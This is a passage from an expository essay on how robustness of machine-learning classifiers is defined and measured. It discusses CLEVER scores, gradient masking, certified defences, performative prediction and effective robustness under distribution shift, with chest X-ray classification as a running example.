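One batch for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, took 8.9 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, 500 batches take about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class, but Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

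A good fit to the sampled maxima is weak evidence about steep places that the samples missed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in a ball with that many dimensions almost all the volume lies near the surface. If the points are spread uniformly, the nearest of the 512,000 will typically be about 4.98 units from the image, while the average untargeted ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10 were between 0.045 and 0.219. The method therefore estimates the slope close to the image from noisy copies in which a typical value is off by about 23 grey levels. It would almost certainly miss a small steep patch at distances as short as those scores.

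### How the scores compare with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared their scores with the average size of the changes that two strong attacks needed to succeed. The table gives some of the results for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits. An MLP is a simple network, here with one hidden layer, and the CNN is a seven-layer network designed for images. Defensive distillation retrains a network on its own predicted probabilities to protect it.

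| Network | ℓ2 change found by attack | ℓ2 score | ℓ∞ change found by attack | ℓ∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.178 | 0.041 |
| MNIST, CNN | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.288 | 0.057 |
| MNIST, CNN with distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.283 | 0.063 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN with distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.024 | 0.004 |

If the scores were true lower bounds, the average smallest harmful ℓ2 change for the MNIST CNN would lie between 0.721 and 1.500. Under ℓ∞, the range would be proportionally wider, from 0.057 to 0.288.

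The CLEVER score ranks the first two networks differently depending on the norm: the MLP has the higher ℓ2 score and the CNN the higher ℓ∞ score. The attacks needed larger changes to fool the CNN than the MLP under both norms, so the ℓ2 score and the ℓ2 attack rank the two networks in opposite orders. Even on the easiest data set in the field, then, describing a network's robustness took two scores, one for each norm.

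A successful attack can show that a score is too high. If an attack flips a prediction with a change of 0.5, a safe distance above 0.5 must be wrong. On Inception-v3, the ℓ2 score was larger than the change found by an attack for 25 percent of images when the attack targeted the least likely class, and for 15 percent when it targeted the runner-up. For two other large networks, the share was never above 4 percent. Weng and colleagues point out that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but it was larger on some small networks. For the MLP on CIFAR-10, with the runner-up as the target, the average score was 0.599, but an attack needed an average change of only 0.262.

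### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that such errors reflect a more fundamental problem than too few samples, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

His counterexample starts with an ordinary, fragile network and puts a rounding step in front of it:

h(x) = ceil(c · x) / c

With c = 255, this rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels. Image files store about that many levels, so the predictions barely change, and an attacker can still fool the network with small changes. But h is a step function, constant between steps, so the gradient of the whole system is zero almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient will be zero, so the estimated slope will also be zero and the score will go to its cap.

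The theorem requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. The system then meets the theorem's conditions. If the ramps take up one part in a trillion of each step, the chance that any of 512,000 sampled images, with 3,072 values each, touches a ramp is about 0.16 percent. The system's true slope can be up to a trillion times that of the original network, so the true bound is close to zero while the estimate is at its maximum.

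This can happen even without a deliberately built staircase, because computers round numbers. Some artificial neurons get so close to their upper or lower limit that the gradient through them rounds to zero, and the user gets an excellent but misleading score with no warning.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models that the defences' own designers had chosen. They also list warning signs, such as an attack without access to the gradients doing better than one that uses them, or an attack with no limit on the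 size of the change sometimes failing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and measuring it directly.

Athalye and colleagues' techniques included Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which gives an attacker a useful gradient despite the rounding. The attacker runs the image through the network as usual, rounding included, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. Because the rounded image h(x) is close to the original x, this gradient is accurate enough to guide an attack.

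Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied to Goodfellow in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) by adding BPDA to their method. They explained that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore bypass a staircase function. They tested the extended method on a large ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. With the runner-up as the target class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The scores did not rise to the cap, so the fix worked in these cases.

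This fix works only for masking that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already granted that a user who was aware of the staircase could remove it. The reply also covers some accidental masking. CLEVER uses raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and it samples many points around the image. But the reply doesn't offer a solution for masking that has some other cause and that the user doesn't know about.

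The same paper introduces a second-order score, which takes curvature into account. Let γ be the margin, b the slope at the image itself and a the greatest curvature in the ball. A change of size s then leaves a margin of at least γ − b·s − a·s²/2, and this reaches zero at

s = ( −b + √(b² + 2aγ) ) / a

For a margin of 1, a slope of 2 and a curvature of 4, the safe distance is 0.37. In tests on a small network, the new score was higher than the old one for 82 percent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 percent when it was a random class. The formula works only for smooth networks. Its curvature term is again estimated from samples, so Goodfellow's objection to estimated bounds still applies.

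### Estimates and certificates

CLEVER estimates robustness but does not certify it. Dividing the margin by the slope L would prove a prediction safe only if L were the true steepest slope or a proven upper limit on it. Pin-Yu Chen, who worked on CLEVER, later co-wrote a paper stating that the score is not a certified radius.

Some certificates come from tracking every possible change through the network. In the linear example with weights 3 and 4, if each input can move by up to 0.1, the margin of 1 can fall by at most 0.7, so the prediction is safe. Interval bound propagation does this layer by layer, passing on a range of possible values instead of a single value. The calculation takes a lot of time and memory for large networks. The ranges also tend to be wider than necessary, so a safe prediction may not get a certificate.

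Randomized smoothing is more practical for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified ℓ2 radius as

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁) ]

Here E₀ is a cautious (low) estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, and E₁ is a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited number of votes. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change.

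Both CLEVER and randomized smoothing rely on random samples, but only smoothing provides a guarantee. Smoothing estimates a share of the vote, which is an average of zeros and ones, and statisticians can bound the error of such an average without knowing anything about the network. CLEVER estimates a maximum, and an unknown function can always have a steep spot that the samples missed. Smoothing also uses no gradients, so the staircase wouldn't distort its estimate.

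The guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky sample could overstate the winning share. It also covers the voting system, not the original network, so a hospital would have to classify many noisy copies of every X-ray to benefit from it.

### What an exact distance would leave out

If someone could calculate the smallest harmful change exactly, for any network and any image, that would fully resolve Goodfellow's objection. The resulting number would still not account for most of the ways the X-ray classifier can fail.

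A classifier that labels every X-ray normal never changes its answer, so its score is perfect. On the Maryland data, where 1.2 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, it would also be 98.8 percent accurate. Cullen and colleagues make the same point with a smoothed classifier that gives one class 75 percent of the vote on every input, so every input gets a certificate. Label noise causes a milder version of this problem, because a network that has confidently learned wrong labels can have a wide margin around a wrong answer. Weng and colleagues skipped misclassified images in their tests, but a tester can do this only if the test labels are correct.

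The distance also describes only the area around one image. In an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by one grey level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.88, which is almost as far as a radius of 1 allows. If a new hospital's scanner makes images ten levels brighter, even the same patient's X-ray would be far outside that radius, and other patients' X-rays may be further away still. Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of 2 means little on its own, because all the images in a data set might be within that distance of each other, or none of them might be.

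Movement and blur create the same difficulty. If a patient shifts so that a sharp black-and-white edge running the height of the X-ray moves by one pixel, 224 pixels change from black to white. That change has an ℓ2 size of about 15, though a radiologist would hardly notice it. The classifier may well still get the image right, but a radius of 1 doesn't cover a change that large. Rotations usually fall outside the radius for the same reason.

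A guarantee in one norm can be almost worthless in another. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of r covers changes to all the values at once only up to r/√d each. A radius of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image therefore covers changes of 0.009, or about 2.3 grey levels, while the standard test allows attackers 8. On an ImageNet picture, the same radius covers a third of a grey level. Conversely, an ℓ∞ radius of 8 grey levels doesn't rule out an attack that changes a single pixel by 9.

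Finally, someone may have altered the image before it reached the classifier. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is right. If an attacker has already made the classifier label a pneumonia X-ray "normal", the altered X-ray can have a certificate too, and its radius measures how far the image is from getting a different answer, possibly the right one. Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where not to look. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions.

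They also consider the reply that some protection is better than none, which seems right when the certificate matches the threat. If the original image is clean and correctly classified, and the attacker can't exceed the stated limit, no attack will succeed, including those that nobody has invented yet. Testing with existing attacks can't establish that. But a hospital rarely knows whether those conditions hold.

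### General scores since CLEVER

CLEVER remains in use. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists it among the measures of network robustness, and researchers have continued to propose alternatives. *RDI* (2025) compares how far apart a network's internal representations are for images of the same class and for images of different classes. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes.

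The way researchers validate these scores is somewhat circular. *RDI* cites its score's correlation with the attack success rate as evidence, and calls that rate the gold standard. Weng and colleagues also checked CLEVER against attacks. If attack results are too biased to measure robustness, agreement with them is weak evidence that a new score is any better.

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) proposes a successor to CLEVER that averages scores over images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling real ones, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular test set. For each image, it takes the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25. If the correct class has a probability of 0.80 and the most likely wrong class 0.15, the score is 0.81. Each image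 needs only one pass through the classifier, and the method ran up to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

The paper presents this number as a certified lower bound on the smallest harmful ℓ2 change, which is hard to accept because the number depends on how the network converts raw scores into probabilities. This conversion has an adjustable setting, the temperature, and lowering it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. That raises the GREAT Score without changing the predicted classes or, therefore, the smallest harmful change. With a low enough temperature, almost every correctly classified image would score about 1.25, even on Weng and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 CNN, which an attack fooled with an average change of 0.195. CLEVER avoids this particular problem because multiplying all the raw scores by a constant changes the margin and the slope by the same factor.

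Choosing the temperature for the GREAT Score can also depend on attack results. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between the GREAT Score and the RobustBench leaderboard was 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. It rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the results of an attack. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) criticise this dependence and instead choose the temperature that best matches the networks' ordinary accuracy, which gives a correlation of 0.87. Their method needs no attack, but because the score is tuned to agree with accuracy, it is not a very independent measure of robustness.

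More usefully, Shah and colleagues split the score by class. Two ImageNet networks with average scores of 0.36 and 0.28 each had at least one class with a score of 0.000. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the 17 networks, and networks with higher averages tended to have larger gaps between classes. A hospital's classifier could have a similar average and still have no protection for one disease.

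Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, write that "no universal robustness metric exists" for adversarial attacks, but they offer a single score from 0 to 100. Their tool, AURORA, runs several attacks on models that work with tables of data. The score is 100 minus the average of three kinds of damage: errors chosen by the attacker, changed predictions and lost accuracy. Attacks that produce impossible data count for less.

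Silva and colleagues tried AURORA on a model that detects intrusions into computer networks. Against attacks suited to tables, the model scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks and 13 when they counted only the most effective ones. AURORA labels the first score "robust" and the second "not robust". Against attacks designed for images, the same model scored 83 and 73. Those attacks had entered values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1, so AURORA discounted nearly all of their successes. Silva and colleagues use the 83 to show how a user can misjudge a model by testing it wrongly. Choosing between 65 and 13 is harder because it depends on whether the model's operator expects a typical attacker or the strongest one.

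## One definition with blanks to fill in

A score such as CLEVER fixes in advance what has to stay stable and what may change. Freiesleben and Grote leave both open. Their definition has four places, and a claim that a system is robust is complete only when someone has filled in all of them:

- The *target* is what has to stay stable, such as a classifier's accuracy.
- The *modifier* is what changes, such as the brightness of the X-rays.
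- The *modifier domain* is the range of changes that the target has to withstand, such as any brightening of up to ten grey levels.
- The *tolerance* is how far the target may move, such as two percentage points.

The system is robust if no change in the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. As a formula,

for all m in D_M: d_T( T , T | do(M = m) ) ≤ α_T

T is the target, M is the modifier, D_M is the domain, and m is any value of M in that domain. d_T measures the distance between two values of the target, and α_T is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets M to m rather than waiting for cases in which M happens to have that value.

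This difference matters in a hospital. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate on sharp X-rays and 80 percent accurate on blurred ones. The patients who can't hold still may also be the sickest and the hardest to diagnose, so blur might not explain the whole gap. If a tester blurs the sharp images and accuracy falls to 87 percent, blur accounts for three of the ten points. The system is robust if the target *would* stay stable under every change in the domain, even if nobody carries out all of those changes.

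Whether the classifier is robust also depends on how the blanks are filled in. If brightening the images by up to five grey levels lowers accuracy by one point, and brightening them by up to ten lowers it by three, the classifier is robust over only the smaller range with a tolerance of two points. With a tolerance of three points, it is robust over both.

The words "for all" mean that one bad case in the domain breaks robustness, however rare it is, whereas methods for estimating a model's uncertainty give unlikely cases less weight. A classifier that withstands 14 of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions is therefore not robust over the list, even if its average performance is excellent. To express the usual average in this formula, a tester has to build the averaging into the target.

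### Why researchers mean different things

Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for the disunity. First, people may want robustness for different purposes. The makers of a self-driving car worry about attacks, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus worries more that people will react to the forecast. Second, "robustness" may be an umbrella term for things with no shared structure. Third, it may reduce to a concept that statistics already has, such as generalization.

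They accept that purposes differ, but they reject reducibility, arguing separately that robustness is not the same as generalization. They use the definition itself to argue against the "no shared structure" explanation, since if the known kinds of robustness all fit one formula, those kinds share that structure.

How much this proves depends on how hard the formula is to fit. Freiesleben and Grote allow almost anything in the making and use of a model to be a target or a modifier. Their only requirement for pairing the two is that the modifier come earlier in the process, because otherwise changing it could not affect the target. A formula this permissive could fit things that have little to do with each other.

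### Filling in the blanks

The table gives one possible set of entries for each of the four forms and for two cases that stretch the definition. The particular limits are only examples.

| Form | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | AUC of the trained network | Training labels | Up to 2 percent of labels switched | A loss of 0.05 |
| Domain shift | AUC | Hospital | A list of named hospitals | A loss of 0.05 |
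| Common perturbations | Average accuracy over a list of corruptions | Image quality | The switch from clean to corrupted images | A loss of 5 points |
| Adversarial examples | A single prediction | Pixel values | Changes of up to 2 grey levels per pixel | None |
| Shifts the model causes | Accuracy | The data the model meets in use | Whatever data result from using the model | A loss of 5 points |
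| Stability of explanations | The highlighted part of the image | Pixel values | Noise too faint to see | 10 percent of the highlighted area |

By these standards, Jang and colleagues' network was not robust to label noise, and Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier was not robust to a move to Indiana, since the AUC of each fell by roughly 0.1.

Label noise fits the formula less well than the other three forms. A tester who changes the training labels has to retrain the network, so the result describes a training method rather than a finished model. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can't run this test. Freiesleben and Grote set aside deliberate tampering with training data because they focus on changes in deployment.

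Adversarial robustness fits the definition in more than one way. The table treats a single prediction as the target, but Freiesleben and Grote describe an attack as a shift in the deployment data, with accuracy as the target. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate on clean images and 60 percent accurate under attack. By their account, it is not robust if the tolerance is below 30 percentage points. The table's version gives a separate result for each image and none for the classifier as a whole.

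### Shifts that the model causes

A bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, but it works just as well with loans. Borrowers belong to a riskier group (X = 1) or a safer one (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is

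1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the prediction's own effect. Let both be 0.2. A model trained on data from before anyone used predictions has θ = 0.2, so it gives the riskier group a 70 percent chance of default. Once the bank acts on this, 74 percent of the group default. The bank retrains on the new data and predicts 74 percent, and now 74.8 percent default. Further retraining brings θ ever closer to

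μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

where the model predicts 75 percent and 75 percent default. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining would no longer change it.

The stable model has a higher squared error than the model at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33, where the error is lowest. The lowest-error model predicts that 83 percent of the riskier group will default, and 77 percent do. Exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. A bank that judged its model by accuracy alone would therefore have a reason to make the riskier borrowers' prospects worse.

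Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the data change little enough in response to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss function curves. In one of their counterexamples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with retraining the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Freiesleben and Grote call the conditions for a stable result very demanding.

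All this fits the definition, with accuracy as the target and the deployment data as the modifier, but the tester no longer chooses the domain. With a list of hospitals, every classifier gets the same test, whereas here the data depend on which model is deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that certifying a model as stable requires only the data it produces, while certifying it as the best possible model would require knowing how the world would react to every alternative.

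### Explanations as the target

A radiologist may want to know why the classifier reported pneumonia. A common answer is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. Freiesleben and Grote count explanations among the possible targets, and cite evidence that a little noise can change these maps a great deal. Someone can also make other popular methods give any explanation they want by altering how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

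An explanation can change while the prediction stays the same. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tests concept bottleneck models, which first identify features that people can name and then use them to choose a class. On the RIVAL-10 image collection, a small amount of noise in the network's internal representation changed none of the predictions, but the rate of flipped concepts was 0.32. Measuring only the predictions would have made the noise seem harmless. On a collection of bird photographs, the same amount of noise changed 31 percent of the predictions.

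Some saliency maps have the opposite problem and hardly change when the *model* changes. They are robust by the definition, with the explanation as the target and the model as the modifier. Yet a map that looks the same whichever model produced the answer can't explain much about that model. Freiesleben and Grote agree that this kind of robustness is a bad sign. Filling in the four blanks therefore doesn't settle whether stability is desirable.

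### Attempts to unify the mathematics

In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy and that it depends only on the classifier and the problem, not on the algorithm used to measure it. Under the second postulate, CLEVER is a tool for estimating robustness, not a measure of it.

Their framework describes changes with a rule Q, which gives the probability that an input x turns into some other input x′. The basic measure is the probability that the classifier f gives the changed input the same answer:

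ρ(x) = Q( f(x′) = f(x) | x )

The overall score adds this up over all inputs, after applying a function H and a weight G:

R = ∫ H(ρ(x)) · G(x) dx

G can give common inputs more weight, and H determines whether the score describes an average or a guarantee. Suppose a classifier keeps its answer on every blurred copy of one X-ray and on 96 percent of the blurred copies of another. The average is 98 percent if H leaves these probabilities unchanged, but 50 percent if H turns everything below 100 percent into zero. The same formula covers the usual tests for both blur and attacks.

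Tibo and colleagues also show how their measure relates to accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate, and the changes alter the correct answer for 1 percent of inputs and the classifier's answer for 5 percent. Its accuracy on the changed inputs is then at least 90 − 1 − 5 = 84 percent.

This framework and Freiesleben and Grote's definition can give different results for even a very simple classifier, such as one that labels every X-ray normal. That classifier gets the highest possible score under Tibo and colleagues' framework, as it does under CLEVER. But its accuracy would drop from 98.8 percent at Zech and colleagues' Maryland hospital to 66 percent at Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was far more common, so it would count as fragile under Freiesleben and Grote's definition with accuracy as the target. Both results are reasonable, because Tibo and colleagues' score depends only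 on whether the classifier's answers change, while accuracy depends on how often those answers are right.

The framework also works better for some forms than for others. For large shifts, Tibo and colleagues concede that Q is very difficult to specify in advance, so they learn from unlabeled examples of the new data instead. The framework does not cover wrong training labels, because it takes the trained classifier as given.

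Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, builds the worst case into training. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, give its general form as

min over models θ of [ max over distributions P in B of (average loss of θ on P) ]

B is a set of distributions around the training data, and the choice of B determines which changes the model is protected against. If B contains reweighted versions of the data, the model has to perform well on a new mix of patients. If B contains every data set made by moving each image by at most ε, the formula becomes the one for adversarial training. *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) defines robustness to attacks this way, as performance that holds on every nearby data set.

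Somebody still has to decide what "nearby" means. Suppose four X-rays lie 1, 2, 5 and 9 units from the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who can move each one by up to 2 units can fool the classifier on two of them. If only the *average* move has to stay within 2 units, the four moves can total 8 units, which is enough to fool it on three.

DRO doesn't extend naturally to bad training data. Blanchet and colleagues explain that it protects against the worst case among changes that come after training. In robust statistics, which goes back to Huber, the data is already damaged and the analyst tries to undo the damage. The analyst therefore minimizes over both the model and the plausible clean data, looking for the pair that fit each other best.

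The two approaches can give very different answers. Of the ten readings in the earlier example, nine were 10 and one was mistyped as 1,000. An analyst using squared error might allow the odd reading's share of the data to be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. The pessimistic formula sets the share to 20 percent, as if such readings might become twice as common, and gives an estimate of 208. The optimistic formula sets it to 0 percent, which excludes the reading as a mistake, and gives 10. A hospital with mislabeled X-rays usually wants the optimistic formula.

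DRO also has a rival framework, based on the map from models to the data they produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that this map is broad enough to include adversarial attacks, because an attacker reacts to the model in use too. The same attack can therefore count as a special case of either framework, so a framework's ability to include other kinds of robustness is not strong evidence that it has identified what they have in common.

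### A limit on being robust everywhere

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, approaches the concept from another direction. He doesn't define robustness but lists four properties that one might want it to have, and proves that they can't all hold unless the behavior in question is trivial. A "behavior" here is something an observer can see the model do, such as classifying an image as a 2. The model shows it *robustly* on an input if it also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs. The principles are:

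1. **Factivity.** If the model robustly shows a behavior on an input, it shows that behavior on that input.
2. **Robustness.** Whenever the model shows a trustworthy behavior, it shows it robustly.
3. **Countermodels.** If the model doesn't show a trustworthy behavior on every input, there is some input on which it robustly doesn't show it.
4. **Moore-closure.** If a behavior is trustworthy, so is the fact that a small change can't trick the model into it. (The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it".)

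Suppose two images count as similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed ε, and one can turn any realistic image into any other through a series of tiny steps, with a realistic image at each step. Take an X-ray that the classifier labels "pneumonia" and one that it labels "normal", and connect them with a chain of realistic images in which neighbors are less than ε apart. If every label is trustworthy, and therefore robust, the second image must get the same label as the first, the third the same label as the second, and so on to the end of the chain. The last image must then be labeled "pneumonia", which contradicts its label of "normal". The classifier can avoid this contradiction only by giving every realistic image the same label.

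Hornischer compares this to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a person who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If feeling cold always guaranteed feeling cold a millisecond later, the person would still feel cold at noon.

The general theorem holds without a distance or a chain. An input is borderline if the model doesn't show the behavior there but does on some similar input. Suppose a trustworthy behavior has a borderline input. By Moore-closure, not being borderline is also a trustworthy behavior, and the model fails to show it on this input. Countermodels then implies that some input is *robustly* borderline, meaning that it and all inputs similar to it are borderline. The model therefore doesn't show the original behavior on any of those similar inputs. But by the definition of borderline, it must show that behavior on at least one of them, which is a contradiction.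 So a trustworthy behavior has no borderline inputs, and therefore no boundary.

How bad this is depends on the data. If the images of two classes form separate clusters with a wide gap between them, a classifier can give one answer throughout each cluster and be robust everywhere. Handwritten digits may come close to this, but images of pneumonia probably don't, because the disease ranges from severe to barely visible.

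Hornischer considers three ways of making "similar" precise. To compare them, suppose each X-ray is described by a single number, its severity, between 0 and 1, and the classifier reports pneumonia when that number is above 0.5.

Uniform robustness uses the same ε for every input. With ε = 0.1, an X-ray at 0.55 gets the label "pneumonia" but its neighbor at 0.48 doesn't, so the label isn't robust. This notion satisfies all four principles and is therefore trivial. Hornischer considers it too strong.

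Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have *some* safe distance, however small. That distance is 0.05 for the X-ray at 0.55 and 0.0001 for an X-ray at 0.5001, so every report of pneumonia is robust. This notion avoids triviality by giving up Countermodels, but it is too weak. A typical neural network is a continuous function, so any network that reports a stop sign when its score exceeds 0.9 counts as robust, however badly its makers trained it. Requiring a minimum safe distance would bring back the uniform notion and its problem.

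Probabilistic robustness requires the answer to stay the same with a probability above some threshold when the input changes at random. Suppose the threshold is 70 percent and the random changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. An X-ray at 0.6 keeps its label with a probability of 84 percent and passes, while one at 0.51 keeps it with a probability of 54 percent and fails. Hornischer calls this notion a promising start, but his example of how it can avoid triviality has only two possible inputs. In the severity example, the results for individual X-rays are sensible, but the classifier still isn't robust everywhere because its reports just above 0.5 fail the test.

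*Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) tries to rescue the non-uniform notion by replacing ordinary distance with human judgments of similarity. The developer would specify which cases the classifier must classify correctly and robustly, such as clearly visible stop signs, and accept errors on others, such as parking signs or signs in terrible weather. The model of similarity would then follow from those choices. This may well be more useful than a fixed ε, but only because the developer has decided which cases matter.

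Freiesleben and Grote's definition is compatible with the theorem, which rules out one way of filling in the blanks, where the target is every single prediction, the domain is the same distance around every input, and the tolerance is zero. If the target is instead average accuracy and the tolerance is two percentage points, a classifier can be unstable on a few borderline X-rays and still count as robust.

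### Whether a shared form unifies anything

Suppose one company calls its classifier robust because its accuracy holds up at five new hospitals, and another because no change of two grey levels per pixel alters its predictions. Both claims fit the definition, but a hospital can't use the definition to decide which classifier is better, or to infer anything about the first kind of robustness from a test of the second. Tibo and colleagues leave open whether a good score on one of their measures guarantees even a minimum score on another, and a definition that covers both measures doesn't provide that guarantee.

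Freiesleben and Grote would probably reply that they never promised a single kind of robustness. They describe their contribution as "a common language for robustness research", and they treat the domain, the tolerance and the measure of distance as settings to adjust for each study. They say that the choice of domain always depends on the context, and they think a universal domain would make little sense because every model does badly on some distribution. They accept that people want robustness for different purposes, so they can accept that the settings will differ.

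This is a good but limited answer. A common language makes incomplete claims easier to spot. Weng and colleagues called CLEVER "comprehensive", but its entries in the four blanks would be only a single prediction, the pixel values, a ball in one norm and no tolerance. The language also allows for targets that a narrower account would miss. Tamponi and colleagues adopt the same relation but define robustness as the stability of the system's performance, which leaves no obvious place for explanations.

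The reply is weaker as an argument against calling robustness an umbrella term. The definition shows that claims about robustness have a common form, but claims about bridges and currencies can also take the form "X stays roughly the same when Y changes". Grouping the kinds of robustness together would help an engineer only if they shared causes or remedies, and the definition provides no evidence of either. The contrast between DRO and robust statistics is evidence against a shared remedy, at least for bad training data.

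## The view that robustness is only accuracy on new data

A sceptic can accept Freiesleben and Grote's definition and still doubt that anyone needs it. A hospital, for example, wants its classifier to be right about its own patients. If researchers can measure that as accuracy on new data, and raise it by training better models on broader data, a separate concept of robustness adds little. Olawale Salaudeen, a machine learning researcher who opposes this view, describes it in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* as a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

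The sceptic makes an empirical claim and a conceptual one. The empirical claim is that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data are also more accurate after the data shifts. The conceptual claim is that "robust" means only "accurate on new data", which could be true even if accuracy on ordinary test data were a poor predictor of accuracy on new data.

### The trend line

Tests on photographs strongly support the empirical claim. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard models, 86 meant to be robust (through methods such as adversarial training or special data augmentation), and 30 trained on far more data than the usual training set.

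Most earlier tests altered existing images. Taori and colleagues concentrated on seven natural shifts, which use unmodified images from a different source. Researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles, and other sets consist of video frames.

All 78 standard models were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set, although people do about equally well on both. But the losses were very predictable: when Taori and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the old ones, the standard models fell almost exactly on a line. The share of the variation that the line accounts for (r²) was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 after rounding, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for the set of video frames with the weakest fit.

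The line is straight on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 98 to 99 percent is about as big a step as going from 50 to 67 percent, because both roughly double the odds of a right answer.

If accuracy on the old images predicts accuracy on the new ones this well, a model that does better on the new images may simply be a better model. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy beyond what the line predicts:

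ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

Here f is the model and β is the trend among standard models. If the trend predicts 60 percent and the model reaches 65 percent, it has 5 points of effective robustness.

This isn't always the number a user needs. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on ordinary images and 75 percent on shifted ones, and another scores 90 and 76 percent. If the trend predicts 70 percent for the first and 77 percent for the second, their effective robustness is 5 points and −1 point. The second model is still the better choice for the shifted images, by one point. Taori and colleagues recognise a related problem, which is that a remedy can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both sets. They add a measure called relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the remedy causes:

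τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f)

where f′ is the model with the remedy and f is the one without it. A useful remedy should have a positive score on both measures.

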